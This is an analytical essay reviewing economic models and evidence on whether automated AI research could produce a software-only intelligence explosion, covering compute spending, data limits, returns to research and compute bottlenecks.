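The size of the world economy doesn't force a slowdown before 2030, but investors could cause one sooner. In the first nine months of 2026, the four companies and Oracle spent $556.9 billion on capital projects and generated $542.9 billion in cash from their operations, according to a Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). Their capital spending had doubled in a year while their operating cash had grown by 29%, and it exceeded that cash for the first time since 2011.

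Continued growth at recent rates requires outside funding. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that the same five companies issued $218 billion of bonds in those nine months. It also reports a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-center companies could spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than they generate. If the estimate covers the same four companies as Fitzgerald's total, their spending would grow by almost 60%, which is slower than in 2026 but still very fast.

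*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that compute can keep growing exponentially only if revenue grows fast enough to justify the cost. Shareholders are getting nervous. Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion of market value in one day in late October after reporting slower advertising growth, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026). But Alphabet kept its spending plan, and its cloud sales had more than doubled in a year. Sales at Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, rose 48%. Some cloud revenue, though, comes from AI companies that are spending investors' money.

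### Construction, power and memory

Larger projects also take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately and buy tens of thousands in about six months. A data center takes one to two years to build, and a new factory for the most advanced chips takes four to five. If investors want to see the returns from one expansion before they pay for the next, these waits slow growth. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster at OpenAI from around 2030 to around 2035.

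That estimate could easily be too pessimistic. Epoch AI itself says the effect might be half as large, and notes that Elon Musk's xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days. Investors also don't always wait for returns. Anthropic has made about $900 billion in purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing, far ahead of its revenue.

Supplying the electricity is a large undertaking. *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI*, from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, cites a JPMorgan projection that companies will build 122 gigawatts of data-center capacity from 2026 to 2030. That is about 80 times the capacity of Meta's Hyperion project, which is at least 1.5 gigawatts and which Epoch AI expected to take four to five years.

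Memory chips are already scarce. Samsung expects the gap between supply and demand for AI memory to widen in 2027, according to Techzine's *Quarterly results* (2026). Meta raised its 2026 budget partly because components cost more, so some of the growth in spending buys no extra computing. In October Microsoft cut its planned spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

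Local opposition has had less effect so far. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-center projects in the first three months of 2026, and that projects canceled over the past three years were worth $85 billion. That is less than an eighth of what the four largest spenders plan to invest in 2026 alone. Developers may build some of the canceled projects elsewhere, and national restrictions would have a much larger effect than local opposition.

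### When public text runs short

More chips help less if developers have no new data to train models on. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress.

Training data may run short sooner because many models are now sparse, meaning they use only a small part of their parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) for each token. *Slowdown After 2028* calculates that a model using one in 32 of its parameters at a time should train on about six times as many tokens per active parameter as a model that uses them all. A standard rule from 2022 recommended 20 tokens per parameter, and Meta later found 40 to be best for Llama 3. Six times Meta's figure is about 240 tokens per active parameter for the sparse model.

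For a fixed amount of training compute, raising the ratio of training tokens to active parameters from 20 to 240 increases the number of tokens needed about 3.5 times, rather than 12 times, because the model also has fewer active parameters. The need for text normally grows with the square root of compute, or about 2.1 times a year at recent rates. At that rate, the same increase would take more than a year and a half.

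Developers can train on the same text several times, but how much this helps is unclear. One commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* argues that large collections are already repetitive in the ways that matter for learning. For a model learning to work out what a building is for, descriptions of 10,000 churches are close to 10,000 copies of one example.

The main substitute for scarce training data is data that models generate themselves during reinforcement learning, which works well in mathematics and coding because results are easy to check. Chan and colleagues think this method also suits AI research, where an agent can test a change and quickly see whether it helped. In biology, feedback may have to come from slow and expensive experiments. The data shortage is therefore a better reason to doubt that progress will be rapid in every field than to doubt that it will be rapid in software.

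Cunningham and colleagues point out that better filtering of internet text probably gives a one-time gain, while AI could help produce more of the data and practice environments used in later stages of training. If so, running out of useful public text would change what developers spend money on but would not necessarily stop progress.

### The price of trial and error

Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning is a very inefficient use of computing as a substitute for learning from text. A model that learns from text gets feedback on every token it predicts. In reinforcement learning, it may write thousands of tokens before finding out whether it succeeded, and a single success or failure contains little information. Ord concluded from OpenAI's published charts for o1, its first reasoning model, that matching the improvement from 100 times as much computing for reasoning takes about 10,000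 times as much computing for reinforcement learning.

Developers could afford huge increases in reinforcement learning at first because it was a tiny part of training. Once it accounts for half of a training budget, another hundredfold increase makes the whole budget about 50 times larger. Letting a model reason for longer avoids that cost, but customers pay for the extra computing every time they use the model.

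In February 2026 Epoch AI replied that long reasoning may not stay expensive, because the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly. It found that costs fell 13-fold a year on five benchmarks. At that rate, a task that costs 100 times what customers will pay would become affordable in less than two years.

This reply is strong for abilities AI already has at a high price, but weaker for abilities no model has yet, because developers must first pay for the training that produces them. At 4.5 times a year, training compute takes about six years to grow 10,000-fold. However, Ord's ratio comes from one early model, and better methods or practice environments could make reinforcement learning much more efficient.

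### No clear slowdown yet

There are a few signs that growth may be slowing. Fitzgerald's total for planned 2026 spending fell slightly between July and October, from $720–745 billion to $720–740 billion. Epoch AI's latest figure for growth in the world's AI computing power is 2.6 times in a year, below its earlier trend of 3.3 times.

But spending is still accelerating. The four largest companies invested over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, while Fitzgerald's figures imply growth of about 64% for all of 2025. New buyers are also arriving, such as SpaceX, which plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

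Whitfill's model gives the long delays, but he doesn't treat them as a settled forecast. In a research note for METR, he and Cunningham write that the evidence for bottlenecks in data, training compute or experiments isn't overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Time horizons have also recently doubled about every four months, while the world's AI computing power has taken at least seven months to double. The compute-slowdown model doesn't predict this difference. Developers may have been using up a one-time gain from reinforcement learning that needed little compute, or AI may already be helping researchers get more out of the same chips.

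## The feedback loop in AI software research

A software-only singularity requires the feedback loop in AI research to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Better algorithms would let a fixed stock of chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which would then find further improvements.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with AI researchers that only write papers. At first the chips can run one researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months to write them. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing, because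 each doubling takes longer than the last.

If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the second doubling takes a month and a half, the third takes just over a month, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months in the model. Real software has limits, so progress would have to slow at some point, but AI could improve enormously first. Progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before, because the workforce has doubled in the meantime.

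### The research equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones introduced an equation that describes this balance for the whole economy. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, also apply it to software:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, and the left side is its growth rate. I is research effort, and θ is a constant. The compute-slowdown model in the previous section has the same form, with experimental compute in place of research effort.

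The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, doubling the growth rate takes four times as many researchers, because they duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the percentage growth that the same researchers achieve.

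Once AI does all the research, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, so I grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ − β). It rises as AI improves if λ is larger than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller.

The returns to research effort, r, equal λ divided by β. When research effort and efficiency both grow steadily, r is also the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort. Progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1.

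### Three runs worked by hand

If λ is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the previous one. The workforce has also doubled, so the time required is multiplied by half that factor. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much work, so it takes about 1.35 times as long. The table shows three runs in which the first doubling takes 30 days.

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
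|---|---|---|---|
| Work compared with the previous doubling | 2.69 times | 2 times | 1.59 times |
| First doubling | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Second doubling | 40 days | 30 days | 24 days |
| Third doubling | 54 days | 30 days | 19 days |
| Fourth doubling | 73 days | 30 days | 15 days |
| Fifth doubling | 98 days | 30 days | 12 days |
| Total | 296 days | 150 days | 100 days |

After a year, efficiency has risen more than 30-fold if r is 0.7 and more than 4,000-fold if r is 1. If r is 1.5, the model predicts infinite efficiency by about day 145, which shows only that the model is no longer realistic by then.

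If researchers get in one another's way, progress speeds up or slows down less sharply than in these runs. With λ at 0.5, each doubling takes 16% longer than the last when r is 0.7, instead of 35% longer. When r is 1.5, each takes 11% less time than the last, instead of 21% less.

### How researchers estimate r

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort. From 1948 to 2014, US productivity grew by 1.41% a year while research effort grew by 5.15%, so r was about 0.27. With a more careful statistical model, Erdil and colleagues get about 0.25. If AI research had returns that low, the loop would fade almost immediately, because each doubling would take eight times as long as the one before when λ is 1.

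Software has much higher returns. Eth and Davidson report Epoch AI's central estimates for several fields:

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a type of optimization | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, efficiency in using data | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 |

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, summarizes Erdil and his co-authors' estimates of r for software as about 1.25. Because this is above 1, a low estimate of r can't explain Erdil's doubts about a software-only singularity.

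Anson Ho later returned to the problem with Parker Whitfill. According to Chan and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and, for language models, 1.07 to 3.21. Only the interval for language models is entirely above 1.

### How little the data settle

Small changes in measurement can move r across the threshold. Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition uses data in which training efficiency doubled about every nine months. OpenAI had earlier found a doubling time of 16 months for 2012 to 2019. With the same growth in researchers, the slower figure would reduce r from 1.4 to about 0.8.

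Research effort is just as hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill used publication records in each field, but language models also depend on work from other fields, such as residual connections, a way of passing information past layers of a network that came from computer vision. Counting more fields would raise r if those fields grew more slowly than language research and lower it if they grew faster. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average growth rate for the efficiency of language models, so they had to assume steady progress.

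More data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The data on US productivity cover 67 years and are much more extensive than the data on AI, but productivity and the number of researchers rose almost in step. Erdil and colleagues calculate that the US series is worth only about three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. They couldn't confidently rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity.

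Another limitation of the estimates is that they use the efficiency of training, whereas the number of AI researchers in the loop depends on how efficiently the finished models run. The two can improve at similar rates. OpenAI found that the computing needed to run image-recognition systems halved every 15 months, close to the 16 months for training. But it is unclear whether the returns to research are similar for the newest language models.

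Some omissions make estimates of r too low. Most leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, such as better tools and prompts. They also miss some gains in ability. A thousand mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one brilliant one, so AI that gets smarter could speed up research more than AI that only gets cheaper.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured progress may come from better data and from a few methods that work best in very large training runs. If so, growing compute produced part of the gains that past estimates attribute to researchers, and r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips.

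Davidson's median for r is 1.2, which he reached mostly by judgment. He started from 1.4 for image recognition and raised it to about 4, because better algorithms also make AI more capable and developers keep improving models after the initial training. He then lowered it to 1.7 to allow for fixed hardware, and to 1.2 because he expects returns to fall as software approaches its limits. Each adjustment is larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1.

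### What the model predicts after full automation

Chan and colleagues calculate how fast progress would accelerate if AI did all AI research, r stayed at Ho and Whitfill's estimates, and nothing else slowed progress. Across the three fields, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01. With these values, each doubling of efficiency would raise the growth rate by about 31%, so the next doubling would take about 76% as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, their estimate of the recent pace. Progress would be ten times faster than today after eight or nine doublings, which would take about a year and a half.

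This result depends on λ as well as r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, although economists usually expect researchers to duplicate some of one another's work. If λ were 0.5 and r stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take more than three and a half years. However, the calculation starts from today's pace and leaves out any immediate jump from having far more researchers.

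That jump is central to Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), in which Davidson and Tom Houlden simulate the years after full automation. They assume that AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This gives a company 900 times as much research labor, but its compute stays fixed and nobody pauses to check that the new systems are safe. The simulation draws the uncertain quantities at random from these ranges:

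- Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8.
- r starts between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- Software can become between a million and 10^16 times more efficient before it reaches its limits, and r falls steadily to zero along the way.

The estimate of the initial speed-up is largely guesswork. One cited survey asked just five researchers how much this AI workforce would speed up AI progress overall, and their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times. The range for r is also too wide to settle whether r is above 1. It implies a probability of almost 60% that it is, but lowering the whole range by a third would cut that to about 40%.

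Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that software alone would compress at least three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress at least ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, when compute was also growing. For comparison, about three years separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT, and about three more separated ChatGPT from OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

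The equation treats progress as continuous, but a frontier training run can take three months or more. If each generation of AI could design only a slightly better successor and then had to wait months for it to train, the loop couldn't become very fast. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use some of the efficiency gains to shorten training. With a 30-fold gain, for example, developers could train a model with ten times as much effective compute in a third of the time. They could also improve existing models without retraining them from scratch. Davidson and Houlden tried a version of their simulation that uses part of the software progress to shorten training, and their broad conclusions held.

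### A speed-up without a runaway

A company that suddenly had 900 times as much research labor could make progress much faster even if r were below 1. The larger workforce would first produce a one-time speed-up. In a runaway, progress would then keep accelerating as AI improved itself.

The 60% figure depends almost entirely on the initial, one-time speed-up. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent AI progress came from software, so making three years of total progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as usual. They treat equal proportional increases in the initial speed-up as equally likely, and their range gives about a 60% chance that it is at least sixfold. The table compares their results with what would happen if progress stayed at its new pace after the initial speed-up and never reached the limits of software.

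| AI progress | Time taken | Simulation | Constant pace after the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 1 year | 60% | 60% |
| At least 10 years | 1 year | 20% | 17% |
| At least 3 years | 4 months | 40% | 21% |
| At least 10 years | 4 months | 10% | 0% |

Over a full year, runs in which progress speeds up and runs in which it fades roughly cancel out. The feedback loop matters more for extreme bursts of progress lasting a few months.

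Software progress can be fast for a while even if the feedback loop is fading. In 2025 Eth and Davidson estimated that software efficiency was doubling about every six months, and that a large AI workforce might cut this to a month or two. If the first doubling took one month and r were 0.7, as in the first column of the hand-worked table, progress would return to its old pace after about 14 months, when software would be 64 times more efficient. Eth and Davidson think the first year would bring roughly as much progress as AI had recently made each year from software and hardware combined.

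Other assumptions give a larger result. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* describes a 2026 technical note on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, that also sets r at 0.7. With its author's median values for everything else, the model produces 3.5 years of progress in the first year after full automation, without any growth in compute. Takeoff could therefore be fast even if r is below 1, which could leave governments and safety researchers very little time to react.

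A runaway can also be slow. Suppose r is 1.1, λ is 1, and software efficiency doubles every six months when the loop begins, with no initial jump. Progress would take more than seven years to become ten times faster. By then, software would have to be about 10^11 times more efficient than at the start, which may exceed its limits.

### Greenblatt's 50% and Erdil's 10%

Ryan Greenblatt put the chance that a software-only singularity is feasible at roughly 50%, compared with Erdil's 10%. The estimates differ partly because they define the question differently. Erdil's covers only the next decade, so it also reflects the chance that AI won't have automated research by then. Greenblatt's is the chance that the loop would work once AI could do the research. He counts it as working if it raises effective compute more than 500 times above the existing trend, or roughly five years of algorithmic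 progress.

A one-time speed-up could also meet Erdil's test, a tenfold acceleration lasting a few months, without a runaway. In Davidson and Houlden's range, the initial speed-up alone is at least tenfold about 40% of the time. If Erdil accepted that range, he would have to think full automation of AI research within the decade was quite unlikely in order to keep his estimate at 10%.

He doesn't accept it, because he and Greenblatt disagree about whether more thinking can make up for a fixed stock of compute. Greenblatt estimated, partly from polls, that researchers with a tenth of their usual compute would work about 2.5 times more slowly, so his model makes research input proportional to compute^0.4 × labor^0.6. He also estimated that algorithmic efficiency had been growing three- to fourfold a year, while compute grew fourfold and research labor about 1.6-fold, after allowing for duplicated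 work.

If efficiency grew 3.5-fold a year, these numbers give an r of about 1.5 when compute and labor grow together, but 0.9, just below the threshold, when only labor grows. Greenblatt's first calculation contained an error that made the result look more favorable. But Davidson argued that better algorithms also make each AI researcher more capable, so each doubling of efficiency may be worth about two doublings of labor. That would raise r from 0.9 to 1.8. After their exchange, Greenblatt moved his estimate to about 60%.

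If Erdil is right to emphasize experiments and real-world data, labor should have a weight well below 0.6 in Greenblatt's model, or a weight that shrinks as the number of AI researchers grows while the number of chips stays fixed. Davidson and Houlden describe Erdil and Barnett as skeptical that the loop could improve algorithms more than about tenfold. But Erdil would put the chance near Greenblatt's original 50% if his arguments about these bottlenecks failed.

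## Whether a shortage of compute would stop the loop

Researchers test most new ideas in AI by running experiments, and experiments need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs. Most of the rest went to experiments and other training that never directly became part of a product. If a company had millions of AIs doing research but no new chips, they would have far more ideas than they could test.

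AI researchers short of compute could still use their chips better, for example by planning experiments more carefully and stopping the failures early. But skeptics argue that these savings would run out, while ideas would keep getting harder to find and each one would take more experiments. Progress would then slow no matter how many AI researchers there were.

### A speed limit for research

Economists describe this kind of shortage with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

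Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is experimental compute and L is research labor, whether human or AI. All three equal 1 today. The weight α measures how much compute matters today, and ρ measures how easily labor can replace compute. The elasticity of substitution is 1 / (1 − ρ), so a negative ρ means an elasticity below 1.

Tom Davidson applies this function to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He gives compute and labor equal weights, keeps K at 1, and lets the number of AI researchers grow without limit. If ρ is −0.2, the term L^ρ shrinks toward zero, which leaves 0.5 inside the brackets. The pace of progress then approaches 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's, compared with twice today's if ρ is −1.

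The table shows these ceilings, along with the results for 900 times as much research labor, the amount in Forethought's simulation of full automation.

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 900 times the labor | Pace with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 times | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5 times | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 17 times | 1,024 times |
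| 0 | 1 | 30 times | No limit |

Estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings between roughly 2 and 100. Researchers at Epoch AI cited an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in US manufacturing. That corresponds to a ceiling of five or six, and they argued that a software-only singularity would then stall before efficiency had improved tenfold. They said they knew of no good estimate for AI research itself.

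The ceilings don't yet account for ideas getting harder to find. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, add this effect and work out when the loop could still run away. If the elasticity is above 1, r, the returns to research effort, has to be above 1. If the elasticity is exactly 1, r multiplied by labor's weight has to be above 1. If it is below 1, ideas would have to get easier to find as software improved. In that case, human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

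### Two answers from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu were also the first to estimate this elasticity for leading AI companies. Their data consist of 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how each company's research compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If companies respond to a 10% fall in the relative price of compute by using more than 10% more of it per employee, the elasticity is above 1, and compute and labor are substitutes.

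By this measure the elasticity was 2.58, easily high enough to allow an explosion. But researchers working on larger models may need larger experiments, so Whitfill and Wu ran a second version in which the input was the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest training runs. This time the elasticity was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without more experiments.

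The same data can support both results. Suppose, for example, that computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, the largest training runs become 100 times bigger, and companies use 100 times as much research compute per employee. A tenfold fall in price has led to a hundredfold rise in use, so the elasticity of compute is 2. But an experiment near the size of the largest run now costs ten times as much relative to wages. Companies still run the same number of these experiments per employee, so the elasticity of frontier experiments is zero.

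The results of their other checks mostly follow the same pattern:

| Data | Elasticity with compute as the input | Elasticity with frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all the checks as qualitatively similar, but the first version's result falls slightly below 1 when they use different compute prices. In their model, a value below 1 prevents a runaway, although the ceiling would be above 300 with equal weights.

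The second version has a more serious problem. Companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Under this assumption, every company in the data can run the same number of frontier experiments every year, however much compute each one takes. The data would probably make frontier experiments look hard to replace even if they weren't, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to something other than final training runs suggests a very different ratio, though the two sources may define training differently. Using the wrong ratio could change both results, but only if the true ratio changed over the decade.

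There is still an argument for the second version. If raw compute were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the analysis shouldn't have changed the result, but the result changed completely. Both researchers later worked on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls the findings inconclusive.

### How much weight to give compute

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill took a simpler approach in late 2025. They assumed an elasticity of 1, which means that adding AI researchers always helps, but helps less if the number of chips stays fixed. They weighted each input by its share of research spending, reasoning that a company in a competitive market spends on each input in proportion to what it contributes. They guessed that compute accounted for 59 to 75% of that spending and used two-thirds.

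Labor's weight is then one-third, so the effective returns to research are a third of r. The central estimates of r, from 1.2 to 1.9, fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, so the loop fades. Even the top of the range for language models falls from 3.21 to 1.07.

The weight on compute matters a lot. Greenblatt's weight of 0.4 would leave the same central estimates between 0.7 and 1.1. The weight also changes Davidson's ceilings, although he describes it as less important than ρ. If ρ is −0.2, the ceiling is 98 with a weight of 0.4, 32 with a weight of 0.5 and about 8 with a weight of two-thirds.

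Spending is an imperfect guide to these weights. Cunningham and colleagues point out that when companies don't choose the cheapest mix of inputs, their spending still shows what they believe each input is worth, but those beliefs may be wrong. Spending also reflects human researchers. If each doubling of efficiency is worth two doublings of AI labor, as Davidson argued to Greenblatt, the adjusted returns rise to between 0.8 and 1.3, which again spans the threshold.

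### Why AI research may differ from manufacturing

Davidson gives several reasons to distrust estimates from the rest of the economy. They usually come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital changes by about a factor of two, while full automation could multiply research labor by thousands. They also count workers without considering how clever or fast those workers are. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one.

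In estimates over longer periods, labor tends to replace capital more easily. Davidson cites the economist Charles Jones's explanation that businesses eventually invent ways of working that suit whatever they have plenty of. This can take decades in an ordinary industry, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganize their work in days or weeks.

He also finds the low ceilings hard to believe because unlimited AI researchers could run smaller experiments, choose and design them better, stop bad ones early, and optimize every part of the software. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of a smaller experiment. He considers a ceiling below 10 implausible, and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He bases these judgments partly on conversations with AI researchers, and acknowledges that a skeptic could accept a low ceiling.

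His most important reply is that compute matters only because it lets researchers run experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, and twice as many AI researchers. Both inputs then double, so research effort doubles too, whatever the value of ρ. The loop would run away if r were above 1, just as it would without a compute bottleneck.

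This works only if experiments on models of a fixed ability remain useful. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, better algorithms make the largest training runs more powerful too, so the number of experiments near that size stays the same. Davidson replies that the largest runs have grown faster than the supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer such experiments than it could ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. That is good evidence against the most extreme version of the bottleneck, in which progress depends entirely on such experiments.

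Josephson (2025) answers in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that leading companies' "small" experiments are now very large. They may use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is probably enough to find methods that work at the frontier. If so, companies don't need to run frontier-sized experiments constantly, but they may still need far more compute than Davidson's reply suggests.

Davidson also argues that AI researchers need only one way to improve AI that isn't limited by compute. If experiments on new model designs required too much compute, researchers could build better tools around existing models or use those models to produce training data. In the production function, by contrast, a shortage of one input holds back all progress.

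He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that compute bottlenecks would matter mainly late in an explosion. But the two ends of that range differ threefold in the first table with 900 times today's labor, so the bottlenecks could matter fairly early.

Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40%. He defines it as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in under a year without more hardware. If software efficiency normally triples each year, that would require more than ten years of progress in one, which is impossible if the ceiling on the speed-up is below 10. If efficiency is improving tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess in an article for Epoch AI, five times today's pace would be enough. The bottom of Davidson's range matches Erdil's 10%, though they define the event differently. Davidson isn't sure that he disagrees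 with Epoch AI's researchers about the likely outcome.

### Methods that pay off only in large training runs

A company also needs compute to benefit from its discoveries. Progress is scale-dependent when new methods save little or no compute in small training runs but a great deal in large ones.

For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained older and newer model designs with different amounts of compute. They compared a modern transformer, the design behind most language models, with an older type of network called an LSTM. According to Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to 10^23 operations gives a gain of more than 20,000 times. Most of this gain comes from the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data.

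Cunningham and colleagues summarize the results as efficiency gains of 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times a year at the frontier. Over ten years, these rates compound to a 58-fold gain and a 9,500-fold gain. Epoch AI gives a slightly lower figure of 2.23 times a year at 10^23 operations.

Josephson and his colleagues at the University of Chicago reached a similar conclusion from a review of past research and some small tests. They trained a small version of GPT-2 with three methods that help at any scale, which together made training about 3.5 times as efficient. By comparison, Josephson credits the transformer with gains of 10 to 50 times at large scale, and guesses that methods like it account for about 99% of all past gains. However, his team tested only one small model and relied on published work to judge which methods need scale.

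Appendix A of the paper by Cunningham and colleagues uses an extreme model to show what this could mean for the loop:

C = min(A, T) × T

In this model, capability (C) is the square of either the quality of the algorithms (A) or training compute (T), whichever is smaller. If A and T are both 100, C is 10,000. If AI researchers then improve A to 1,000 while T stays at 100, C doesn't change. In the usual model, where C is A × T, it would rise to 100,000. Here the better algorithms only help once training compute grows too. If T also reaches 1,000, C rises to a million. The two models are hard to tell apart using past data, because algorithms and compute improved together.

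Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a reason progress might not stall. Companies may have developed methods that suit large runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, or if AI researchers were told to work within a fixed amount, they would look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university researchers already do to some extent. The Chinese company DeepSeek had limited access to advanced chips and trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on more powerful chips for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. But Josephson says the most important methods DeepSeek used still work best at large scale.

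The other reply is that small runs can predict large ones. Gundlach and colleagues relied on this when they extrapolated from LSTM runs that used less than 10^17 operations, a millionth of the scale they extrapolated to. AI researchers could likewise use small experiments to find methods that will work at the frontier, unless such predictions are unreliable, in which case the estimates for the frontier are doubtful too. But predicting that a method will work in a larger run doesn't provide the chips for that run, so this reply is stronger against a shortage of experimental compute than against a shortage of training compute.

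Gundlach and colleagues didn't test the effect of better data, which Ho thinks is the likelier reason AI improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. If AI can keep producing better data, progress may depend less on scale than their results suggest.

### A new model without experimental compute

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) offers the most recent estimate of whether the loop could sustain itself. Its model requires AI to take over research tasks, and to become cheaper to run on those tasks, each at a fast enough rate. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulated cases when the uncertain quantities are drawn from ranges based on published evidence. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability.

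His model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers and, as he acknowledges, leaves out the compute used for experiments, so the 49% is not evidence about whether a shortage of experiments would stop the loop. But his main estimate of the returns from cheaper AI is 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1, which leaves little room for such a shortage. With an elasticity of 1, giving experimental compute a weight of just 7% would bring the estimate below the threshold.

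The paper also identifies efficiency growth as the most useful thing to measure, because knowing how fast AI is becoming more efficient to run would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the simulation produces an explosion. An explosion occurs in none of the cases with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Scale-dependent progress affects estimates of efficiency growth too, because one of Tadepalli's four sources counts only the part of Gundlach and colleagues' gains that doesn't depend on scale, which is about 9% a year. The other three suggest that efficiency grows by a factor of roughly 2.5 to 3.2 a year.

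### Experiments on research itself

Several of these researchers have concluded that more analysis of past data won't settle the question. Ho and Whitfill proposed giving groups of researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing their progress. They also suggested testing how well methods that work in small runs carry over to large ones, and measuring how much software progress comes from better data. Whitfill and Wu said in 2025 that they planned randomized trials to measure the elasticity.

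By September 2026 such trials had only been proposed. Cunningham and colleagues asked AI companies to give teams random amounts of both labor and experimental compute, but cited no results from such a trial. They noted that it would be expensive and suggested using AI agents in place of human researchers to reduce the cost. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would be guesses, but would show whether the people who choose between chips and staff think one can replace the other.

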